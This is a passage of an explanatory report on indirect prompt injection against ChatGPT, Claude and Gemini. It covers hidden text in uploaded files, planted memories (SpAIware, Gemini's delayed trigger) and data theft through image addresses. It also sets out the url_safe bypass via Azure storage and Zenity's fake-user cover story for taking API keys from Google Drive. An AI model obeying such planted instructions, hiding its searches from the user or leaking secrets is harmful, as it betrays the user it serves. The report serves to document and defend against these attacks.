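# Poisoned files and memory leaks in consumer AI assistants

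## How an assistant reads a file, remembers and sends data out

A consumer AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, a system that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Besides answering questions, they read the files people upload, search people's mailboxes and online drives, and keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. These abilities create a security problem, because an assistant may follow instructions in content it reads, such as a file or a web page, as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The injected text is called the payload, and it can be hidden from the person reading the document. A poisoned file is a document that contains a payload but looks ordinary to its reader.

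An attacker who writes a poisoned file usually wants private data that the assistant can read but the attacker cannot, such as access keys in a connected drive, emails, earlier chats and the assistant's notes about its user. Such data is called a stored secret, and sending it to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

### From upload to reply

When a user uploads a PDF and types "summarise this PDF", ordinary software first has to turn the file into text for the language model. A PDF stores the characters on a page along with drawing instructions for their font, size, colour and position. A PDF viewer follows those instructions to draw the page, but a text extractor typically discards them and keeps only the characters. A sentence in white letters on a white background, or in letters too small to read, therefore comes out looking like any other sentence, and the model receives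 text that the user can't see. Giving the model a picture of each page instead would remove some of this hidden text, but words inside pictures can also carry malicious instructions. *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this with an uploaded image.

The assistant then assembles the context, which is all the text the model uses to write a reply. The context usually includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools the model can use, notes from memory, the text of the file and the user's message. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

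If the user wants only a summary, the model may now write its answer, but often it calls a tool first. To do this, it writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, naming a tool and what the tool should do. The software around the model carries out the request, since the model cannot open a mailbox or run a program itself. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model continues. One reply can involve many such calls. Tools search the web, look through connected accounts, save memories, or run code in a code sandbox, a closed computer environment where the assistant works on the user's files.

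Last, the app displays the reply. The model writes plain text with formatting marks, which the app turns into headings, links and pictures. For a picture, the marks contain only an address, and the user's browser fetches the image from that address. In both tool calls and display, the model's text triggers actions in other software, so an attacker who can influence the text can also influence those actions, within any limits the software enforces.

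### No wall between instructions and data

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer in its database, a careful programmer sends the command and the customer's name separately. If a customer types a database command into the name field, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it. Language models lack this separation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the whole problem to the fact that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases.

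Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around the system prompt and the user's turn, and by training models to give text inside a document less authority. But the markers are tokens like any others, and training only changes how likely the model is to obey instructions in the document. Willison points out that a model does not behave identically every time and that an attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways. He is suspicious of filters said to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on how Gemini uses personal data, reports work to increase resistance to prompt injections but gives no figure for how often attacks still succeed.

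Kai Greshake and colleagues named the indirect form of the attack in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker needs no access to the chat and only has to place text where an assistant will later read it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. In such an attack, the user is the victim and has asked for something harmless.

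### How memories get written and come back

A memory is a note about the user that the assistant stores and brings into later conversations. Embrace The Red recorded how this worked in ChatGPT in 2024. When a user asked the model to remember that they liked cookies, for example, it called a tool named "bio", and the app displayed "Memory updated". In later chats, the stored notes appeared in a section at the end of the system prompt, alongside OpenAI's own instructions. Nothing about a note's position suggested that it might have come from a stranger's document.

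By late 2026 all three assistants write memories without being asked. ChatGPT has two memory systems. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the older one keeps a list of saved memories, some added at the user's request and some on ChatGPT's own initiative. The newer one continually updates a broader summary, and users can switch between the two where the option exists. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* traces the newer approach to a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which has picked useful information out of users' chat histories since April 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving paying users in the United States to a new version, with free users to follow within weeks, according to Gangwar (2026), *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. Windows Report says that in OpenAI's own tests,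 factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. ChatGPT presumably now recalls planted notes better too, just as it does genuine ones, though these tests did not measure that.

Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. On 25 August 2026 Anthropic switched to writing memories during the chat, according to its announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so a fact from one chat can be available in the next. The memories are short files, one per topic, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, shares them when it runs in the cloud. Memory is on by default for most users. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.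 These rules concern privacy and don't cover a planted instruction about, say, how to format every reply.

When the Memory setting is on, Gemini refers back to saved chats and generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from them. Memory requires a separate setting, Keep Activity, which controls whether Gemini saves chats. Users can also store standing instructions by entering them manually or asking in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, includes the example of a request for vegetarian recipes only.

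Whether a stored note then enters a new chat depends on the product. OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, and does not search the whole history every time. Gemini also has to select. Venkatachary explains that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, while a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which picks out and condenses the pieces that seem to matter for the request. Claude's older memory placed one summary, refreshed every 24 hours, in every new chat outside a project. Anthropic does not specify whether all of the new topic files enter a new chat or only some. On paid plans Claude can also search past chats, and the user can see each search as a tool call in the conversation. Selection gives a planted memory fewer chances to affect a chat, unless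 its wording makes it look relevant to almost anything.

Someone who has opened a bad file will want to know how to get rid of what it left behind, and here the differences are practical:

- In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so the user has to remove both. The memory summary is only a high-level view, and OpenAI warns that it can omit details that ChatGPT still draws on. The button "Don't mention this again" hides a fact without deleting its source.
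- Claude lists everything it remembers under Topics in the settings, where the user can read, edit or delete each file. Memories outlive the chat that produced them. Pausing memory keeps the files, and resetting it erases them for good, as Anthropic explains.
- Gemini gained a comparable view only in November 2026. Its Memory summary lets the user rewrite or delete single lines and keeps a history of the changes, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere. Removing a line leaves the original chat in place, as TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* notes, and switching Memory off does not erase what Gemini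 has already learned. To stop Gemini from using a past chat, Google tells users to delete that chat.

All three also offer a temporary or incognito chat that adds nothing to memory, which partly protects a user who opens a doubtful file. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still read existing memories unless the user picks the "Unpersonalized" option before it starts, so a payload in the file could find secrets stored there.

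### Connectors

A connector is a link that lets the assistant search or read another of the user's accounts, such as Google Drive or Gmail. OpenAI now also calls this an "app", and Google uses the name "Connected Apps". Once the user has signed in to the other service and granted access, the model can call the connector as a tool. The model writes a search query, the service returns matching emails or documents, and their text is added to the context. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who wants restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Without the user naming any email, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking, looks for past reservations to learn the user's tastes, and combines the two.

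Because the assistant can search the user's data through a connector, a stored secret does not have to be in the context when the poisoned file arrives. The file can contain an instruction to search for the secret, and the connector will run that search with the user's permissions.

Gemini's connections to Gmail, Drive, Photos and other Google services are off until the user turns them on. Users can also add outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, but Google states that it does not control, monitor or secure those services. ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its memory as well as in single chats, and OpenAI lists Gmail as a possible source, depending on plan and region. Disconnecting an account stops future access but leaves copies in old conversations. Google therefore tells users who want Gemini to stop using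 information from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions the information, because Gemini can still access it if they do only one.

### Three conditions for theft

An assistant that obeys a stranger's document does not necessarily leak anything. Willison names three capabilities that together make theft possible, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
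- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
- the ability to communicate outward

A poisoned file can leak a user's data only if the assistant can read the file, remember information and send data out. An assistant that can't send data out can still do other harm, such as misleading its user or deleting their saved memories.

An assistant with memory and a connected mailbox meets the first condition as soon as the user sets it up. Reading an uploaded file meets the second. A mailbox can meet both, since it holds private messages and anyone can add to it by sending an email. Outward communication is therefore the condition a company can most easily restrict without making the product useless. Willison lists seventeen cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and June 2025, including attacks on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude's iPhone app. The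 vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such a fix doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the next document it reads, which helps explain why new cases kept appearing as people found other routes.

### An image address as a way out

An exit channel is any feature that makes a request an outsider can observe. Sending an email is an obvious one. Loading a picture is less obvious, and it works because a web address can carry data as well as a location. Take this invented address:

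`pictures.example/sun.png?colour=green`

The part before the question mark names a computer and a file on it. The part after is a parameter, which is a label with a value. Websites use parameters for harmless purposes such as choosing a size or a language. When a browser fetches the picture, it sends the whole address to the computer named in it, which can log every address it receives. The log's owner can then see that someone's browser requested an address containing "green".

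Suppose a document instructs the assistant to end its summary with this picture and to replace "green" in the address with the user's favourite colour, which is stored in the assistant's memory. The model writes the address with "blue" in it. The app detects the marks for a picture and fetches the picture from that address. The user sees a small sun, or nothing if the image is a single transparent dot, and the owner of the log learns the user's favourite colour. The same method can send anything that fits in an address. In 2025, researchers used it to take access keys from a connected Google Drive.

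A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it, whereas a picture loads automatically. Researchers call a leak "zero-click" when it needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant, though some use the label even when the victim has to upload the poisoned file and ask for a summary.

The usual defence is for the app to check an address before fetching anything from it, often against an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the assistant may contact. If the list includes a service where an attacker can rent space and read the logs, data can still leak through that approved address.

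### Immediate and delayed leaks

An immediate leak happens within one chat. The user uploads the file, and the model follows the instructions hidden in it. The model gets the stored secret from its existing context or through a tool call, then sends it out through an exit channel, perhaps while the user is still reading the summary. The attacker gets what the assistant can access at that moment.

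In a delayed leak, the payload makes the assistant save a note to memory that is really an instruction. The user gets a normal-looking summary, closes the chat and perhaps deletes the file. Days later, in a conversation about something else, the assistant loads the note into the context and the model acts on it. Until someone removes the note, the attacker can obtain secrets that did not exist when the file arrived, such as whatever the user types the following week. Willison's three conditions still apply, but they no longer have to be met in the same chat, because the untrusted content can come in during one chat and the private data can go out during a later one. A safeguard that blocks outward communication only while a suspicious file is open would not stop this leak.

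*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It sorts 116 papers by when an attack takes effect, and counts an attack as carrying over between sessions through stored state only if something writes to memory. Six of the papers concern these memory-layer attacks, twice as many as before May 2025, and Chu found no benchmark that tests for them among papers up to April 2026. One person did the sorting, so the counts are approximate. Chu also lists a web document that corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later as a "production incident", but cites no case of this happening.

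Anthropic states that once Claude has used a linked account from its Personal Finance feature in a chat, it is designed to save nothing from that chat to memory and not to search it later. This prevents bank details from resurfacing in another conversation and stops a payload in the same chat from storing an instruction in memory. Data could still leak during the chat if Claude had a way to send it out.

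## Planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, 2024–2025

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, and by early September both free and paying users had it, according to The Hacker News. By May, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, was testing whether a stranger's document could write to ChatGPT's memory. He started with false facts about the user, and within a month he had planted an instruction that sent every later conversation to his own server.

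### False memories from a document, a picture and a web page

In one test, Rehberger linked a Google Drive account to ChatGPT and mentioned a document from that account in a chat. The document listed things to remember. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used them in a new chat. He had already used instructions in an uploaded image to make ChatGPT save memories. Embrace The Red reports that he could add dozens of false memories at once, and that a simple injection could delete every memory the user had. The user's main warning was the "Memory updated" notice above the reply.

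Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read Rehberger's test page but did not call the memory tool, and he wondered whether OpenAI had added a hard rule to the software around the model that switched tools off once outside text entered the chat. But when the page asked for a picture and a memory together, ChatGPT sometimes produced both, which a hard rule would have prevented. Rehberger concluded that the resistance came from a language model judging the text, perhaps a second model that OpenAI used as a filter. In a follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he put the success rate of his improved pages at close to 100%, but gave no count of trials. One page was less reliable when the user already had memories. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture based on the user's stored memories, so outside text could make the model use memories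 as well as change them.

A planted memory can also disable the assistant. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger planted a memory that stopped ChatGPT from working in one chat after another until the user found and deleted it.

He reported the memory writing to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability.

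### A check that only the web app carried out

An attacker who plants a memory still needs a channel for sending stolen data out. One well-known channel in ChatGPT was the images it displayed. In April 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described how Roman Samoilenko had used the address of a single-pixel image to send out chat data. Rehberger reported the same channel to OpenAI that month. Microsoft's Bing Chat also had the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 with a standard web setting that tells the browser which sites a page may load content from (Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). OpenAI released its first fix, its own check called url_safe, in December 2023.

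Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's safety check for images in ChatGPT's replies. Before fetching an image, the web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI server to check whether it was safe. If the address failed the check, the app did not fetch the image, and the attacker's server received nothing.

OpenAI did not publish the criteria, and some addresses on Rehberger's site passed while near-identical ones failed. He made one image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits. Nine of the 36 passed, which was enough to spell out "hi" with one request per letter. Such a leak is slow, and a user or OpenAI could notice the burst of requests.

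The larger gap was that OpenAI's server ran the check only when an app requested it. The phone and desktop apps have their own code for displaying replies, and the server can't block image requests that don't pass through it. Any app that didn't request the check therefore went on loading images from anywhere.

In December 2023, Rehberger found that the iOS app lacked the check and warned that each app would need its own fix. The macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked it. He guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the app for speed, because ChatGPT shows a reply while the model is still generating it. Checking on the server would have protected every app at once.

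### SpAIware

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a video of an attack that combined the two weaknesses. He named it SpAIware, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* sets out the chain for the macOS app:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to analyse an untrusted document or open an untrusted web page. Rehberger's demonstration used a web page.
2. The payload makes the model call its memory tool and save an instruction to add an image to future replies, with the conversation written into the image's address.
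3. The user opens a new chat, and ChatGPT loads the instruction into the context along with the genuine memories.
4. The user types a message. The model answers it and adds the image, whose address now contains the message and the answer.
5. The macOS app fetches the image without consulting url_safe, and the attacker reads the text in the server's log.

The last two steps repeat with every message, in every new chat, until someone deletes the memory. The image can be invisible, so the user may see only an ordinary reply.

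The payload stopped working sometime in July. Rehberger found another version that worked and used it in the video he later published. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September.

ChatGPT should not have let a stranger's text write to the user's memory, and the app should not have fetched an unchecked address. OpenAI addressed the second problem by bringing url_safe to the app, but Rehberger stated that a web page or document could still store arbitrary memories. The fix also did not remove instructions already stored in users' memories, and he advised users to review theirs and delete anything suspicious.

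*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical study of such attacks, gives some support to the decision to restrict the exit. Its model of SpAIware treats memory as untrusted content, because each new session loads whatever an attacker may have put there. The paper proves that if loading memory itself triggers the restriction, its security guarantee holds whatever the memory contains. The model can't assess the other remedy, trusting memory but blocking writes to it after the assistant has read outside content, because that would require tracking what memory holds from one session to the next.

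The guarantee assumes that no data can get out, but url_safe left small gaps. Gregory Schwartzman, a computer scientist in Japan, had found a similar gap in June 2024 in ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages. ChatGPT would open only addresses that appeared in the prompt, so that the model couldn't compose a new one containing private data. Schwartzman's attack, described in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), supplied a ready-made address for each age group and had the model open the one that matched the user. The attacker could then tell the user's age group by seeing which address the model opened. A more elaborate version could send a postal code, up to ten characters per prompt.

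Schwartzman also described how an attacker could use memory to learn the user's age if ChatGPT did not yet know it. A first injection would tell ChatGPT to note any clues the user gave, and a second, perhaps a month later, would retrieve the answer. In his demonstrations, the victim had to paste a long text into the chat, which is more than SpAIware required.

### ChatGPT after the fix

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had found a way for an attacker to send ChatGPT new commands after planting a memory. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, ChatGPT read a page on the code-hosting site GitHub and saved an instruction to check there for commands at the start of every conversation. ChatGPT cached pages it had read, so returning to the same page would have given it old commands. Rehberger therefore had ChatGPT keep a count in memory and open the next page in a numbered series each time. Commands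 on these pages made ChatGPT change the user's stored name and generate an image.

According to the same post, the September fix covered iOS and macOS, but the post gives no date for Android. It also describes a way to bypass url_safe through an approved cloud storage service. OpenAI had still not closed this bypass when Embrace The Red published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025.

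Tenable, a security company, independently found that web content could still plant memories. By then, ChatGPT passed web searches to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable presumes that OpenAI intended this separation to contain injections. But a comment posted under a blog article could make SearchGPT include instructions in the text it returned to ChatGPT, which then followed them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* says the company sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024 and lists no fix by 16 March 2025. Tenable's later *HackedGPT* describes seven flaws and attack techniques, some of which exposed memories and chat history, and reports that they were also present with GPT-5.

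OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025, which blocked the attacks that Rehberger had shown at Black Hat Europe 2024, including the leak through cloud storage. ChatGPT may now load an address that OpenAI's crawler has already indexed or that the user typed, but not one that the model has just composed. When the check detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, but says that his letter-by-letter trick of 2023 remains possible, since an attacker with a large website could assign one of its indexed pages to each letter. He also points out that every team at OpenAI has to remember to build the check into its product, and that the macOS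 app was exposed because it lacked the check. These changes don't stop a document from writing a memory, which OpenAI limited separately and later.

### A delayed trigger in Gemini

While testing Bard, Gemini's predecessor, in November 2023, Rehberger noticed that an injected instruction could make the assistant search for flights or hotels but not open the user's email or documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* infers that the software refused to use sensitive tools in any turn (one user message and the reply to it) that had read untrusted content. ChatGPT had no such rule. The refusal lasted only for that turn, so Rehberger emailed himself an instruction for the assistant to carry out at the user's next request. He had Gemini display the email, then asked something else, and Gemini fetched a document from his Drive and printed it in the chat.

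The same restriction appeared to protect the memory feature Google gave paying Gemini subscribers, but the same delay bypassed it. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published by Embrace The Red in February 2025, demonstrated this with a document about Albert Einstein. The user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote a normal one, but instructions in the document made it add a sentence saying that it should save certain facts if the user gave one of a few everyday answers, such as "yes". The summary ended by offering to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user accepted, Gemini saved a false nickname, a false age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When later asked for the user's age, it answered 102.

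A rule that lets only the user's own turns trigger sensitive tools works only if the user wants everything that happens in those turns. Gemini read the document in the first turn, so the software withheld the memory tool. The second turn added only the user's "yes", so the software allowed the tool again. But the summary, including its condition, was still in the context. The user meant "yes, tell me about Einstein", and the model treated the word as permission to save the planted facts. To prevent this, the software would have to treat the chat as untrusted for as long as the context contained the document's text or anything the model wrote under its influence. Rehberger recommended asking the user to confirm every sensitive action once a chat becomes untrusted.

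Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024. Google classed it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, but left the product team free to fix it. The likelihood rating is easy to defend because the victim had to upload the document, overlook an odd sentence in the summary, answer with a trigger word and then ignore a visible notice with a link to the saved facts. The impact rating is more open to argument. Google had already closed the image channel in Gemini, so the planted memory could mislead the user but had no known way to send data out. Rehberger replied that the harm to one affected person could still be significant, and that a longer response from Gemini would make the planted sentence harder to spot.

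Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google changed anything. A year later he had not amended it, though Google may have fixed the problem without announcing it. Other researchers also reached Gemini's memory. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, pointed to a study that demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Its five classes of threat included "permanent memory poisoning".

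### When is a false memory a security flaw?

OpenAI pays outsiders who report security flaws through the platform Bugcrowd. The programme's rules exclude "model safety issues" because these are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Problems with a model's output qualify only if they have a "directly verifiable security impact". TechTarget quoted the same exclusion when the programme launched, before ChatGPT had a memory, so OpenAI did not invent it to dismiss Rehberger's report.

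Rehberger said he would have liked to know the reasoning behind the decision, but the rules suggest a possible explanation. Nobody broke into an account. The model controls when ChatGPT saves memories, and here it made a mistake, as it does in every prompt injection. No one knows how to prevent such mistakes reliably. The app showed a notice, and the user could delete the memory.

Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's data. In security, integrity is the guarantee that only authorised people can change the data, and its loss counts as a failure even if nothing leaks. An outsider who can fill a user's profile with false information, or wipe it, has broken that guarantee. Rehberger also proposed remedies that ordinary software could provide without a better model. It could ask for confirmation before deleting all memories, limit how many the model may add at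 once, or withhold the memory tool after the assistant has read a stranger's document. Gemini already had a partial version of the last one. These remedies weaken the argument that there was no discrete bug to fix.

OpenAI did fix SpAIware, which suggests that the company fixed flaws only if they let data leave the account. But its programme judged Schwartzman's report "non applicable" even though he had demonstrated that personal data could leave. MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, told him that it could not list a flaw in a web application that customers do not control. Japan's information security agency cited OpenAI's terms of use, which it read as making users responsible for what went into ChatGPT and what came out.

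Rehberger has the better case in principle. If ChatGPT misunderstands its user and saves a wrong fact, that is a quality defect, but if a stranger's file causes the saving without the user's approval, the stranger has gained the power to change someone else's data. What the stranger writes affects only how serious the flaw is. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* come close to this view. They distinguish abuse risks from security vulnerabilities, but accept prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. Rewards depend on probability and impact, and range from a mention in Google's hall of fame for a report rated low on both, as Rehberger's was, to $13,337.

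Both companies now accept more kinds of report. Google's AI bug bounty programme of October 2025 excludes prompt injection itself but covers attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, and it pays up to $20,000 for changes to a victim's account or data in Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme for risks that are not conventional vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts injections by third parties that make an agent leak data or take a harmful action, if they work at least half the time. The announcement does not mention memory, so a researcher who reported a false memory today would still have to persuade OpenAI that saving it was a harmful action.

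## An uploaded document that took API keys from Google Drive, 2025

SpAIware sent out the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies. Once OpenAI let ChatGPT search connected accounts, an attacker could also target data that the user had never mentioned in a chat. On 6 August 2025, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity demonstrated this with a single document that made ChatGPT search a connected Google Drive for API keys and send them to the attacker. An API key is a string of characters that a program gives an online service in place of a password. Anyone with a copy can usually use the service as if they were the owner.

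Zenity called its findings AgentFlayer, a name that also covers attacks on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Einstein and other workplace assistants. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a post by the company's research arm, describes each step of the ChatGPT attack, including a first attempt that failed. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and promoted it in the press release about the findings (Zenity, 2025), so its broadest claims need more caution than the steps it documented.

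### A summary that turns into a search

The attack starts with a document that contains a payload in tiny white text, about 300 words long according to TechSpot. When the user uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the model receives the hidden words along with the visible ones. People often upload files from strangers, so an attacker can wait for someone to upload the poisoned one. Zenity Labs also warns that malicious employees could poison every document they have access to, or send colleagues long, respectable-looking files that the recipients are likely to want summarised.

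The payload instructs the model to skip the summary and search the connected Drive for API keys, write them into the address of an image and include that image in the reply. To keep the user from noticing, the model must not mention the search, must keep its answer short and must end with a friendly remark. It must also avoid formatting the address as code, because the app would then print the address instead of loading the image.

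The connector searches Google Drive with the user's permissions, so an attacker doesn't have to break into Drive. TechSpot reports that Andy Wen, a senior director of security at Google Workspace, said the weakness is not specific to Google's platform. Zenity Labs agrees and expects the same method to work on GitHub, SharePoint, OneDrive or any other service a user connects.

### The cover story

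ChatGPT is reluctant to handle requests for sensitive information, so a direct instruction to find keys and send them elsewhere might well have failed. Zenity's payload uses a story to get around this reluctance.

The injected text begins by imitating the markers that close a file's text, so that everything after them seems to come from outside the document. The rest is in the first person, as if the user had typed it. This supposed user writes that there has been a mistake and no summary is needed. He or she claims to be a developer with a deadline that day, whose whole team is waiting for testing keys stored somewhere in the Drive. The text also claims that the strange image address belongs to a placeholder picture in the project's documentation.

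The false markers and the first-person wording make the request look like the user's, and the deadline supplies a reason to comply. If the user had typed it, ChatGPT could reasonably have carried out the search, since people are entitled to look for their own keys in their own files. The request is malicious because a stranger wrote it, which the model can't reliably detect.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through lies and pressure. In 2025, outside researchers reported one example to OpenAI, a polite email about a company restructuring. It asked for an employee's name and address to be submitted to a "compliance" system and claimed that the assistant already had full authorisation. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request.

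OpenAI says that filters which sort incoming text into harmful and harmless usually miss such messages. To catch them, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the circumstances. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI also says that most attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT's training makes it refuse, but it gives no figure. Zenity Labs does not say how many times it tried its payload, so its demonstration shows that a convincing story can get past the model, but not how often.

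### A trusted host with space to rent

In Zenity's first attempt, the image address pointed to a service that developers use to test web requests. ChatGPT replied without a picture, and no keys arrived. Zenity Labs attributes the failure to url_safe, the check on image addresses that OpenAI introduced in 2023, which rejected the unfamiliar host. The model had apparently followed the payload's instructions, and only the image request was blocked.

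Zenity then pointed the payload to a picture on Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service where customers rent space for files. The url_safe check accepted addresses there, presumably because many legitimate websites use the service to store their pictures. Microsoft owns the domain, but each customer can log requests for their own files, including the parameters at the end of each address. This time the picture appeared in the reply, and Zenity's log recorded the keys.

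Microsoft had no part in the theft. The check judged the address by Microsoft's ownership of the domain, but the person reading the log was a Microsoft customer. Trusting a cloud storage domain means trusting everyone who can rent space on it, which is almost anyone.

Blocking images from untrusted domains was already a common fix for this kind of leak. In June 2024, Willison wrote that GitHub had applied it to its programming assistant, Copilot Chat, after similar leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. The fix works only if attackers can't read the request logs of any trusted domain. In a post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger says data can leak through a site if the check accepts the site, a simple web request can carry data to it, and the attacker can see what it received. He had found two domains that met all three conditions, one of them Azure's. He reported the Azure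 bypass and several others to OpenAI in October 2024, ten months before Zenity's talk.

Rehberger recommended that OpenAI publish its list of safe domains and let business customers set their own lists. Publishing the list would also help attackers, but they can already find approved hosts by trying them, as he and Zenity did. A company with its own list could leave out every storage service that rents to the public, but this would also block legitimate pictures stored there.

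OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two other reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. A trusted site may redirect a visitor to an untrusted one, so a check on the first address misses the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, and people may learn to click through warnings without reading them. The tightened url_safe therefore checks the exact address rather than the domain. Zenity's picture might pass under its plain address, but adding a user's keys creates a new address that OpenAI's crawler can't have visited.

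If an address fails the check, ChatGPT may ask the user to approve it. On a help page, OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that reveals the user lives in London. The user may want that link, but OpenAI warns that a third party could have lied to ChatGPT to get it sent. A city name is easy to recognise in an address, but a user could approve a link that leaks an API key without realising it, because the key looks like the random strings found in many harmless addresses.

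By the time of Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a later study of ChatGPT's connectors, ChatGPT refused to add parameters to a URL even when explicitly told to.

### Where the chain could have broken

The attack depended on every step succeeding. A single change at any step would have stopped it, though each change has a drawback or gives only partial protection.

| Link | Change that would have broken it | Cost or gap |
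|---|---|---|
| Invisible text reaches the model | Remove text that a reader can't see before passing the file to the model | Attackers can use visible text deep inside a long document |
| The user uploads the file with Drive connected | Keep Drive disconnected while working on strangers' files | The user has to remember, and loses the search when it would help |
| The model takes the cover story for the user's request | Train the model to refuse instructions found in files | Training lowers the odds without giving a guarantee |
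| ChatGPT searches the Drive | Have the software ask the user before any connector search once a stranger's text is in the context | Legitimate tasks, such as comparing a new contract with old ones, also trigger the question |
| The model writes the keys into an image address | Refuse any address that the model has composed itself | Some useful links need a new address |
| The app loads the image with the reply | Load outside images only when the user clicks on them | Replies appear without pictures, and some users will click |

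An SC Media article on several security talks, including Zenity's, reported the maxim "Once tainted, always untrusted," which implies that an assistant should ask the user before searching a connector. Rehberger had recommended the same kind of confirmation for Gemini. Even Gemini's weaker safeguard, which restricts sensitive tools only within a single turn, would have stopped Zenity's attack, because the upload, the search and the image were all part of one turn. An attacker could then have tried Rehberger's delayed trigger, however.

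Zenity's speakers distinguished between soft and hard boundaries. *Pwn the Enterprise*, their write-up of the talk, criticises the belief that AI will solve the problem. Training a model to refuse is a soft boundary, because the right wording may get past it. A rule that ordinary software enforces is a hard boundary, but it blocks only what its designers thought to forbid. The url_safe rule was also enforced by software, and it failed because it permitted too much.

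The owner of the keys could also have prevented this theft by keeping them out of Google Drive and in a secrets manager, a tool programmers use to store keys and passwords. That wouldn't protect contracts, medical letters or other private documents that people have good reason to keep in a drive.

### How many clicks is "zero-click"?

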